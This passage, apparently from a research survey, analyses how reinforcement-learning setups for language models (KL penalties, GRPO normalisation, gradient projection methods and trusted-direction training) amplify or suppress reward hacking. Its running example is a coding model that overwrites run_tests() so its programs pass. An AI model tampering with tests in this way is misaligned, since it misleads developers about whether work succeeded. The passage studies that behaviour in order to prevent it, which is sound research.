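The starting model determines where the zone lies. Exploits and honest responses are equally common when Δ equals b × log((1 − p₀)/p₀), where p₀ is the exploit's starting share. At b = 0.05, this midpoint is 0.35 for a starting share of 0.09%, 0.23 for 1%, and 0.69 for one in a million. A rare exploit therefore needs a smaller penalty than the break-even rule implies. The exploit in the plot has an advantage of 0.65 before any penalty. With a perfect monitor, the break-even penalty of 0.65 leaves it at its starting share of 0.09%. A penalty of 0.50 holds its share to about 2%, while a penalty of 0.30 leaves Δ at the midpoint of 0.35 and the share at 50%.

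The same penalties reduce exploitation much less if earlier training has made the model more likely to use the exploit. A model that starts out exploiting 1% of the time ends up exploiting 92% of the time despite a penalty of 0.30. This may help explain why cheating examples mattered so much in Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data, where they made up 1.2% of the examples, although a model need not cheat at the same rate as its training data.

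GX-Chen and colleagues tested the flip on a toy problem with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75 and a starting log-probability of about −4.05, and the other a reward of 1.0 and a starting log-probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts that the optimum switches from one answer to the other at b = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. In their results, the preference switched between b = 0.15 and b = 0.10.

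Only the ratio of reward to b matters, so tripling every reward has the same effect as dividing b by three. GRPO complicates this by rescaling the rewards in each group. On a problem where every honest attempt fails, an exploit that nets 0.01 after its penalty gets the same advantage as one that nets 1. GRPO can therefore strongly reinforce an exploit that gains almost nothing after its penalty, and a KL penalty chosen for the raw rewards may be too weak to prevent this.

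The formula also applies to each prompt separately. With the same b and starting share, a problem where Δ is 0.60 ends up at 99% exploits and one where Δ is 0.10 ends up at less than 1%. A training set with equal numbers of both would have an overall exploit rate of about 50%, which looks like a compromise even though the model almost always picks the same side on any given problem.

### When the exploit and a correct answer earn the same

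The example treats honest work as one option with a fixed average reward, as if the policy could not influence which of its attempts succeed. But the exact formula applies to individual responses, and two responses with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, whatever b is. Without a penalty, a correct program earns as much as an exploit, so if the model starts with 35% correct programs and 0.09% exploits, exploits make up 0.26% of the passing programs both at the start and at the optimum.

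By this reasoning, an exploit should never dominate the answers to a problem that the model can sometimes solve. But Wong and colleagues saw exploits outnumber correct programs. Problems the model never solves can explain part of that, since they give training no correct programs to reinforce. The rest probably arises because prompts share parameters, whereas the formula assumes the policy can adjust its answers to each prompt independently.

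Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer. Some versions used a different wrong answer for every problem, and others used the same one for many or all of them. Wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses before training, and that share would be the same at the KL optimum.

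Actual training gave 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem and 16% when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. This difference essentially disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own parameters. With shared parameters, accepting an answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. Overwriting run_tests() works on every coding problem, so it resembles the version in which exploits did best.

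The 16% figure is unreliable because the ten runs behind it ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting value. But at three times the learning rate, all ten runs amplified the universal wrong answer, by 60 percentage points on average. Whether the exploit grew therefore depended on the learning rate, which does not appear in the formula.

### Compromises that no fixed weight reaches

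So far the front has been a straight line. A third policy might solve most of a problem and tamper only with the test it can't pass. If its ethics score is 0.5 and its task reward is 0.8, it lies outside the line between the honest and exploiting policies, and it has the highest weighted sum of the three for every w from 0.4 to 0.9. Weighted sums do select a compromise when the front bulges outwards like this. In Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' garbage game, the policy that broke no norm but ignored the bin was a compromise of this kind.

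If the compromise policy's task reward is only 0.6, it lies below the line between the honest and exploiting policies. It beats the exploiting policy only when w is above 0.8 and the honest policy only when w is below 0.5, so no weight selects it. Choosing between the honest and exploiting policies by coin flip would do better, with an average task reward of 0.675 at the same ethics score. The weighted sum's inability to select the compromise policy therefore matters only if the model cannot randomise in this way.

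Language models sample their responses at random, so in principle a weighted sum of objectives can produce a compromise. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show in *SURF* that, with a KL penalty and a policy that can take any form, every point on the Pareto front is the unique optimum for some weight. But equal steps in the weight do not give equal steps along the front. When they trained a half-billion-parameter model to write summaries that were both good and faithful, with b = 0.05, evenly spaced weights produced points whose largest gap was 5.9 times the smallest. Choosing the weights adaptively reduced this ratio to 2.9, though it varied widely between evaluation batches.

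A real network's parameters limit which policies it can represent. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) works out the consequences for linear networks in which several prediction tasks share one hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as tasks, the network can fit every task as well as possible, and the front shrinks to a single point that any weighting of the tasks reaches. With fewer units, the tasks compete and the achievable results form several curved surfaces. A balanced outcome can lie in a valley where these surfaces meet. A weighted sum can't reach an outcome there, because a flat plane pushed in from outside rests on the peaks and never touches the valley.

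They confirmed this on robot-arm data by training a network with a single hidden unit to predict three torques. They tried 100,000 random weightings, and the solutions clustered where the network did well on one or two of the torques. Two methods that combine the gradients in other ways found balanced solutions.

Hu and colleagues proved that fixed weights can miss good compromises, but their result doesn't transfer easily to penalties for exploits. It covers only linear networks whose tasks share the same inputs, and only the narrowest and widest hidden layers that still force the tasks to compete. In that setting, weighted sums reach the whole Pareto front if the signs of the tasks' best predictors can be flipped so that no pair is negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, so the failure needs at least three. Training with a task reward, an honesty term and a length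 penalty would have enough objectives, but nobody has shown that a language model's front has regions that weighted sums can't reach.

Weighted sums have also worked better in larger networks than this theory suggests. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex multi-task methods on popular benchmarks. Hu and colleagues accept such findings and say the field lacks a theory to explain them.

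Later work on language models has not settled the question. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights miss parts of the Pareto front and that weights should change during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. Their first method, used with GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened answers from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%.

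That method multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the latest model has extended the front, so the balance between the objectives stays the same. A factor common to a whole group cancels out in the GRPO formula given earlier, so it is unclear why the method should help there. Their second method shifts weight between objectives, and it beat three fixed weightings on all three goals. That is better evidence for changing the weights, but faster or steadier learning could produce the same result even if the front has no valleys.

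*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) also reports irregular results from weighted sums in language-model alignment and attributes them to non-convexity. That explanation is plausible, but the effects of non-convexity are hard to distinguish from noise or unfinished training. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes guarantees for non-convex neural policies as an open problem. Newer theory has made the idealised case much clearer. In that case, the switch between objectives appears as a steep change in the outcome as the weights vary.

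A constraint can select a compromise directly. If the developer requires an average ethics score of at least 0.9, the best policy in the two-policy example exploits exactly 10% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the multiplier on the constraint must equal exactly 0.65 in this example, the weight at which all mixtures tie, and any error makes one of the two pure policies best. With a KL penalty, each multiplier has a single best policy. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) trains models with 1.3 billion parameters this way, maximising one objective subject to lower bounds on the others, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies how to make the final policy of such a procedure converge. Constraints are useful for goals like brevity, where the developer wants a middle value, but less so for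 cheating, because few developers would choose a 10% rate.

### Training that stops early

All of this describes optima, and training may stop long before it reaches one. A model that exploits 0.09% of the time produces an exploit in only about one in seventy groups of sixteen responses, so a short run may end before the exploit rate has had much chance to rise, even if the optimal rate is 99%. If the rate is 27% at the last checkpoint, the model could have settled at a stable compromise, or it could still be moving from one extreme to the other.

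One way to tell them apart is to train twice, once from the ordinary starting model and once from a copy that already exploits, with the same reward and the same reference model for the KL penalty. If both runs approach 27%, the balance is probably real. If each stays near where it began, or they pass each other, the final rate depends more on the length and path of training than on the weights.

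## Do the two gradients oppose each other, and can the update rule settle it?

If the final exploit rate can depend on the path of training, the way each step combines the two objectives matters. The optimiser normally follows a weighted sum of their gradients. Several research groups have instead tried to detect when the gradients conflict and alter one or both before updating the model.

### What a step towards one objective costs the other

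Let g_t be the gradient of the task reward and g_a the gradient of the alignment objective, each pointing in the direction of improvement. Researchers usually compare them by their cosine similarity:

cos(g_t, g_a) = (g_t · g_a) / (|g_t| |g_a|)

The inner product g_t · g_a multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives a number between 1 (same direction) and −1 (opposite directions). A value of 0 means the gradients are orthogonal, or at right angles, and a negative value is called a *gradient conflict*.

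Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use the inner product to work out what a safety step costs the task. A small step of size η along the task gradient alone raises the expected task reward by about η|g_t|². A step along the sum g_t + g_a raises it by about η(|g_t|² + g_t · g_a). The difference is the cost:

cost to the task ≈ −η(g_t · g_a)

The approximation leaves out terms in η², so it is only reliable for small steps. If both gradients have the same length, a cosine of −0.6 means that the alignment gradient cancels 60% of the task gain from that step. If the cosine is positive, the alignment gradient helps the task. The formula is symmetric, so the task gradient has the same effect on the alignment objective.

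### Opposite scores for the same responses

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, write the GRPO gradient for one prompt as

g = (1/G) Σ A_k ∇log π(y_k)

where G is the number of responses in the group, A_k is the advantage of response y_k, and ∇log π(y_k) is the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose a group contains two honest programs that fail and two programs that overwrite the tests, and an accurate monitor supplies a separate honesty reward.

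| Response | Task reward | Task advantage | Honesty reward | Honesty advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the tests | 3 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Overwrites the tests | 3 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Honest, wrong | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| Honest, wrong | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

Each gradient is a weighted sum of the same four log-probability gradients. The two sums use the same weights with their signs flipped, so one gradient is the negative of the other and their cosine is −1, whatever the model's size or architecture. Raising the task reward from 3 to 300 would change neither gradient, because GRPO standardises each reward within the group.

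A correct honest program in the group reduces the conflict because it earns both rewards. With one correct program, two wrong ones and one exploit, the task advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the honesty advantages are +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. If the four log-probability gradients are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the task and honesty gradients is −0.58. The conflict is therefore strongest on problems the policy can't solve, which are also where the exploit has its largest advantage.

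The result is very different if the honesty objective applies only to chat prompts. Its gradient is then a sum of log-probability gradients for chat answers, so its inner product with the coding gradient depends on how much making a chat answer more likely changes the probability of a program. The inner product may be close to zero, as we should expect for unrelated objectives in a large model, because two random directions in a million-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in magnitude. If the gradients are orthogonal, honesty training has no first-order effect on the exploit.

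Low measured conflict is therefore not evidence that the exploit has gone. Measured conflict can also be low when the exploit has taken over completely, since a group containing only exploits leaves no gradient to compare. The honesty gradient also vanishes if the monitor misses every exploit in the group, because all the programs then get the same honesty score. If the trainer merges the penalty into the task reward, as Khalifa and colleagues did, researchers would have to compute the two parts separately to see any conflict.

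### Why published measurements differ

Published measurements range from almost no conflict to conflict in a large share of training steps, mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest figures come from reinforcement learning on ordinary reasoning tasks. Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately on mathematics, science, logic and coding, and compared the total change in its parameters for each task. With GRPO, the cosine between the changes for different tasks averaged around 0.00001. With supervised fine-tuning, its absolute value was between about 0.1 and 1, and it was negative for some pairs, such as mathematics and coding. The supervised changes were also much larger, with an average length of 7.4 compared with about 0.03 for GRPO. When they trained the model on the tasks one after another, logic accuracy fell from 31% to 9% with supervised fine-tuning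 but rose to 43% with GRPO.

This is partly because the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so any component that all the responses' log-probability gradients share, such as one from their common language or layout, cancels out of the total. Supervised fine-tuning has no such cancellation. It also trains the model on text from another source, which takes larger changes than adjusting the probabilities of the model's own answers.

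Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the inner product between tasks, equal to the product of two terms that measure how much the log-probability gradients vary within a group. The bound would hold even if the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, so it doesn't rule out conflict. The argument for near-orthogonality assumes that the tasks have different, independently sampled prompts, which isn't the case when an alignment objective scores the same programs as the task reward. The cancellation doesn't imply near-orthogonality there either, because it removes what the responses share and keeps whatever distinguishes an exploit from an honest attempt.

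Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different method in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on one task each, then merged the copies' parameters in pairs. Depending on the merging method, the supervised models lost 18–22% of their average performance and the GRPO models lost 7–17%. Reinforcement learning reduced the interference but didn't eliminate it, and the GRPO models still lost 24–56% on logic puzzles. Update sizes in mathematics suggest that much of the difference comes from whether the model learns from its own text or someone else's. The change in parameters had a length of 6.5 for ordinary supervised training, 2.36 for supervised training on the model's own accepted answers, and 0.78 for reinforcement learning.

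None of these tasks is a safety objective. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the conflict between a customer's fine-tuning data and a small set of safety examples as they replaced more and more of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers.

| Share of harmful data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

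The trend is expected, but the cosines are surprisingly small. At a harmful share of 100%, one dataset teaches the model to comply with harmful requests and the other teaches it to refuse them, yet the cosine is only −0.16. Two objectives can evidently reward opposite behaviour and still have nearly orthogonal gradients, as long as they train on different examples. Small cosines can also accompany large effects. At a harmful share of 25%, the cosine was −0.05, but a model trained on the customer's data with safety examples mixed in gave unsafe answers to 37.5% of harmful test prompts.

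*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports conflict in "a large fraction" of steps when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST2, a dataset of film reviews labelled by sentiment. Yi and colleagues also used SST2 as their default task, and found no conflict on average without harmful data. The two findings are compatible because a cosine that fluctuates around 0.02 will be negative in many individual steps. The safety objectives also differed. SafeGrad trains the model to keep the answers it already gave to safety prompts. NeuronGuard switches off the neurons that best separate harmful requests from harmless ones and trains the model to refuse without them, which is a new skill and probably needs larger changes.

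An average over the whole model can also hide differences between its parts. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* scores each attention head, a small unit that moves information between tokens. The score is the head's gradient conflict multiplied by a measure of how much the head matters for general ability relative to safety. The researchers then ran safety fine-tuning on a quarter of the heads at a time. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training the lowest-scoring quarter reduced average general ability from 76.9 to 73.3. Training the highest-scoring quarter reduced it to 54.8 and left the model slightly less safe (77.3 against 81.5).

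A random quarter of the heads gave 70.5 on general ability, so most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding the worst heads. The study does not show that only a few heads have conflicting gradients, because its score combines conflict with importance, and neither predicted the damage well on its own. The researchers report strong correlations between the score and the loss of ability, but each is based on only four groups of heads. They trained only the query weights, which help determine which tokens each head attends to.

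*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) defines conflict in a way that can make it look rare. Its method, COX-Q, trains simulated robots and vehicles to earn reward while keeping their cumulative safety cost below a limit. COX-Q takes gradients with respect to the agent's action, such as how hard to steer, instead of the network's parameters. It checks for conflict only where the expected cost exceeds the limit, and elsewhere it follows the reward alone. This rule would count no conflicts for an agent that stays within its limit, even if every extra unit of reward also brought extra cost.

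### Rules that alter the gradients

A two-parameter example shows how the main methods differ. The task gradient is (1, 0), which points towards the exploit, and the alignment gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.6. Their plain sum is (0.4, 0.8).

*Gradient projection* removes from one gradient the part that opposes the other. To protect the task, the trainer replaces the alignment gradient with

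g_a′ = g_a − (g_a · g_t / |g_t|²) g_t

whenever the inner product is negative. Here that gives (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), which is orthogonal to the task gradient. Adding the task gradient back produces the update (1, 0.8). To protect alignment, the trainer projects the task gradient in the same way. It becomes (1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48), and the update is (0.04, 1.28).

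PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, projects each gradient against the other and adds the results. NeuronGuard chooses at random which one to project at each step, so that neither objective has a permanent advantage. COX-Q adapts the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012. MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If that average isn't zero, a small step along it improves every objective.

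The table gives each objective's first-order gain per unit of step size, which is the inner product of the update with that objective's gradient.

| Rule | Update | Task gain | Alignment gain | Equivalent weights on task and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 and 1 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 1.28) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.6 and 1.6 |
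| Project the alignment gradient | (1, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.6 and 1 |
| Project the task gradient | (0.04, 1.28) | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1 and 1.6 |

The last column shows that each update is a weighted sum. Projecting the alignment gradient has the same effect as raising the task reward's weight from 1 to 1.6. MGDA and PCGrad move in the same direction as the plain sum here and differ only in step length. The same is true of NeuronGuard's random choice, which averages (0.52, 1.04).

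The symmetrical rules make more difference when the gradients have different lengths. If the alignment gradient were ten times as long, (−6, 8), following the plain sum, (−5, 8), would lower the task reward. MGDA would put a weight of only 0.06 on the alignment gradient, and both objectives would improve. However, *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) points out that PCGrad can leave some conflicts in place when there are three or more objectives.

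None of these rules can reconcile gradients that point in exactly opposite directions, as they do for the group with two exploits and two honest failures. MGDA returns zero because the shortest weighted average of two opposite vectors is zero. PCGrad also returns zero because each projection removes the whole gradient. Training on that group therefore stops, whether the policy exploits 5% of the time or 95%. Multiplying the honesty reward by ten makes no difference, whereas in a plain sum of the two gradients, a weight of 2 on the honesty gradient would be enough to reduce the exploit rate.

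Gradient projection is a reasonable way to handle interference, but when the two objectives really conflict over the same response, no update improves both, and the developer has to decide which one to prioritize.

### Protecting the task reward also protects its exploit

One-sided projection builds in that decision, which can easily be wrong. In the example, the task gradient points towards the exploit. After the alignment gradient is projected, the update is (1, 0.8), which moves the policy towards the exploit just as fast as if there were no alignment objective. The alignment score still rises slightly, by 0.04, so a developer watching both scores would see both improve. When the gradients are exactly opposed, the projection removes the alignment gradient entirely.

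A rule that stops the alignment objective from lowering the task reward therefore also stops it from lowering the reward for exploits. This is an inference from the geometry, not an experimental finding. Neither SAVeR² nor SafeGrad, the two papers that show the contrast best, trained on a task with a known exploit.

They protect opposite sides because they treat different signals as reliable. SafeGrad is designed for companies that fine-tune a model on a customer's data, some of which may be malicious, so it treats the safety examples as reliable and projects the customer's gradient. The experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT and 1,000 training examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. Averaged over five proportions of harmful data, the model answered 49.4% of harmful prompts unsafely after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% after SafeGrad. Accuracy on the customer's task was almost the same, at 94.3%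 and 93.7% respectively.

SAVeR² trains reasoning models to be safer and aims to preserve the reward for correct mathematics, code and general answers, so it projects the safety gradient. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while average general ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Coding ability fell more, with the LiveCodeBench score dropping from 39.8 to 33.7. Sun and colleagues prove that the projected safety gradient does no first-order harm to reasoning, but their bound on the total harm includes second-order terms that accumulate over training. The trainer also estimates both gradients from small batches, which may not represent the whole task.

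Removing SAVeR²'s protection for reasoning lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark from 93.1 to 90.6 and the coding score from 33.7 to 32.5. It also lowered a measure of safe reasoning from 78.0 to 68.7, which is odd because projection can only remove part of the safety gradient. The method selects the reasoning examples whose gradients conflict least with safety, and this may account for some of the improvement. If the reward had an exploit, this filter might drop some of the prompts on which the exploit yields the most reward, but nobody has tested this.

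Protecting general ability is much safer when the protected gradient comes from examples of good answers. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called OGPSA, which computes gradients on about 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers and removes everything in the safety gradient that lies in those directions. Unlike SAVeR², OGPSA removes the parts of the safety gradient that would improve general ability as well as the parts that conflict with it. It is also less exposed to exploits, because the examples are fixed and the protected gradient won't start to favor test-tampering when the policy discovers it.

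In the longest training sequence on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OGPSA raised the instruction-following score from 51.9 to 64.0, close to the original model's 64.3. Resistance to harmful requests, measured on the StrongREJECT benchmark, also rose slightly, from 95.5 to 97.1. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OGPSA recovered some of the lost ability to follow instructions (43.3 to 57.7), but safety fell (99.9 to 94.5 on StrongREJECT). The protected directions also go out of date as the model changes. In one Qwen experiment, recomputing them every five steps gave 3.35% on a test of factual recall, while computing them only once gave 1.50%, about the same as not using the method. The OGPSA paper describes its guarantee as local and first-order, as SAVeR²'s also is.

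### Restricting training to trusted directions

If honest work and the exploit require different changes to the model, a trainer could allow only those that honest work requires. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

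They first measured how the direction of training changes when a model starts to hack. For each weight matrix, they found the single direction that accounted for most of the change since the start of training, and compared that direction at steps 20 and 80. In a clean run, the average similarity was around 0.8 for nearly all types of matrix. In a run that learned the exploit, it was about 0.2 lower, and in the least stable layers it sometimes fell below 0.1. The training direction therefore turned much more in the run that hacked. Learning a legitimate new skill might also turn it, so this measure alone would be an unreliable sign of hacking.

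Their remedy starts with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. The K strongest output directions of the resulting change to a weight matrix form the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, the trainer replaces each gradient G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

where Λ gives more weight to the directions that mattered more in the clean training. Everything outside those K directions disappears. This is a much harsher restriction than PCGrad's, which removes one direction and keeps the rest.

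| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

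Gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation, which both steer training towards smoother regions of the loss, only delayed the collapse. Ordinary training used the loophole to reach a proxy reward of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. With one trusted direction, the model did not reach that reward within 400 steps, but with five or ten it did at about step 200.

These results are encouraging because honest performance peaked slightly higher under the restriction than in ordinary training. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the projection slows all learning. A stronger test would restrict training to the same number of random directions, to show whether the clean data matters or any narrow restriction would work. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. It covers one model and one loophole, and the method needs clean examples of the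 task before reinforcement learning begins. The method would also fail if the exploit used the same directions as honest work. Smaller values of K make this less likely but leave the model less room to learn.

### Whether projection beats a well-chosen weight

Since projection with two objectives amounts to changing their weights, a developer could also change the weights directly. The 2022 result from Kurin and colleagues, that simply adding the losses often matches more elaborate multi-task methods, is less surprising in this light. What projection adds is that the weights adjust themselves at each step. When the trainer projects the alignment gradient, the weight on the task becomes

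1 − (g_a · g_t) / |g_t|²

which depends heavily on the length of the task gradient. In the two-parameter example it is 1.6, but if the task gradient shrank to (0.1, 0), it would be 7. A fixed weight can't do this, and whether it helps will depend on the problem.

The formula also makes some of the published gains hard to attribute to projection. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.05 between the two gradients when 25% of the data was harmful. If the gradients had equal lengths, projecting the task gradient would only raise the weight on alignment from 1 to 1.05. Yet 37.5% of answers were unsafe when the researchers simply mixed in safety examples, compared with 4.2% with SafeGrad. The weight would rise much further if the safety gradient were short, as it may well be for a model that is still safe. But SafeGrad also replaces the usual training on refusals with a loss that keeps the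 model's whole output distribution on safety prompts close to the original model's. That change alone could explain much of the improvement.

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* provides a comparison across three models, in which all the attention heads were trainable.

| Model | General ability: start | Plain safety tuning | With PCGrad | Safety: start | Plain safety tuning | With PCGrad |
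|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1 | 36.8 | 59.7 | 67.2 | 90.6 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 | 49.9 | 74.1 | 57.3 | 88.7 | 77.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5 | 26.1 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 73.0 | 58.9 |

On Llama, PCGrad recovered most of the lost ability with almost no loss of safety. On the other two models it lost between a third and two thirds of the safety gain, so it mostly moved them to a different balance between safety and ability. A smaller weight on safety might have had a similar effect. The comparison also favours PCGrad because PCGrad used gradients from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that was also part of the evaluation, while plain safety tuning did not. Mistral's MMLU score rose from 47.0 before training to 53.1 with PCGrad, which suggests that the model was learning the test as well as keeping its existing ability.

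Gao and colleagues tried safety weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 in NeuronGuard, and attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time at every setting. They kept the projection on throughout, so the results show that the method isn't sensitive to the weight, but not that projection is better than a well-chosen weight alone. The missing experiment is a sweep over fixed weights, with and without projection, using the same data and losses.

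### What the optimiser does to the corrected gradient

All the guarantees so far assume that the model moves along the corrected gradient. Most trainers instead pass the gradient to Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Hattler and colleagues explain how both features can bring a conflict back. At the usual setting, 90% of Adam's running average comes from earlier steps, so a correction to the current gradient affects only the remaining 10%. The rescaling then changes the step's direction again.

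The effect can be drastic in the two-parameter example. If a gradient stays constant for many steps, Adam divides each component by its own size, so 0.04 and 1.28 both become steps of 1. Adam would turn all five updates in the earlier table into (1, 1), because both components of each update are positive. That step gains 1.0 for the task and 0.2 for alignment, whether or not the trainer projected the task gradient to protect alignment. In real training, gradients fluctuate and models have far more parameters, so the choice of rule would still make some difference.

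Hattler and colleagues correct for this by cancelling Adam's step for any parameter where the step's sign disagrees with that of the conflict-free gradient. This reduced errors by 19–28% on three physics problems, where a small network had to satisfy both an equation and its boundary conditions. They did not test language models. SafeGrad uses AdamW, a close variant of Adam, so its actual updates are not the ones its projection guarantees.

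## Why does training drift from the balance its designers set?

If a developer gives a task reward and an honesty reward the same weight and trains with GRPO, the two rewards can still have very different effects on the policy. GRPO adds the rewards together before standardising the total, so a reward that hardly varies within a group of responses has little effect on the advantages.

### The reward that varies most

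Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the size of this effect for large groups. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of reward i, σ the standard deviation of the total reward, and X_i the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. The correlation between reward i and the advantage is

Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σσ_i)

The advantage is the total reward minus its mean, divided by σ, so its covariance with R_i is (σ_i² + X_i)/σ. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing this covariance by σ_i gives the correlation.

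If the rewards are uncorrelated, X_i is zero and the formula reduces to σ_i/σ. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √(1 + 25) ≈ 5.10. Their correlations with the summed reward are 1/5.10 ≈ 0.20 and 5/5.10 ≈ 0.98, so the update follows the second reward almost entirely.

The result is worse if the two rewards oppose each other. With the same standard deviations and a correlation of −0.3 between the rewards, X_1 is −1.5 and the first reward's correlation with the advantage becomes −0.10. By Lu and Jiang's covariance rule, training then worsens the first objective even though its weight is positive. In this example, that happens whenever the rewards' correlation is below −0.2. An honesty reward that varies much less than the task reward it opposes could easily be in this position.

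Ichihara and colleagues observed a failure of this kind when they trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese. They rewarded translation accuracy, measured by BLEURT, and the readability of the Japanese text, measured by jReadability. The readability scores varied more. GRPO raised the readability score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One answer in simple English scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A separate judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

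MO-GRPO standardises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. With this change, Llama scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and the judge preferred its translations 68.8% of the time.

A similar experiment with Chinese suggests that the main problem was a loophole in the readability score. The original Llama model failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of its translations. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, and MO-GRPO reduced it to 5.6%. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language lowered the rates to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. By standardising each reward separately, MO-GRPO had reduced the incentive to use the loophole, but ordinary GRPO did nearly as well once the penalty closed it.

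Adding rewards together before standardising them also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, so that each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. The GRPO formula gives the responses advantages of −1 and +1 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. A response that meets both goals therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that meets only one. GDPO, like MO-GRPO, standardises the rewards separately, which doubles the advantages in the 0-and-2 case. It then rescales all the advantages in the batch together.

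Standardising each reward separately does not break every tie. Suppose three responses all total 1, two by meeting the first goal and one by meeting the second. With equal weights, the first reward's advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the second's are −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so they cancel exactly, although Liu and colleagues say that the method preserves a signal in this case. Exploits and honest failures tie in the same way, because exploits earn only the reward for passing the tests and honest failures earn only the honesty reward. If a group contains nothing else, training stalls, as it did under the symmetrical gradient rules.

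This may be why MO-GRPO changed models so little when Ichihara and colleagues rewarded them both for scoring well with a reward model that favours long answers and for matching a reference length. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's reward-model score moved only from 5.55 to 5.51, and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome when two important goals oppose each other, but it would be a poor one for a model that already cheats.

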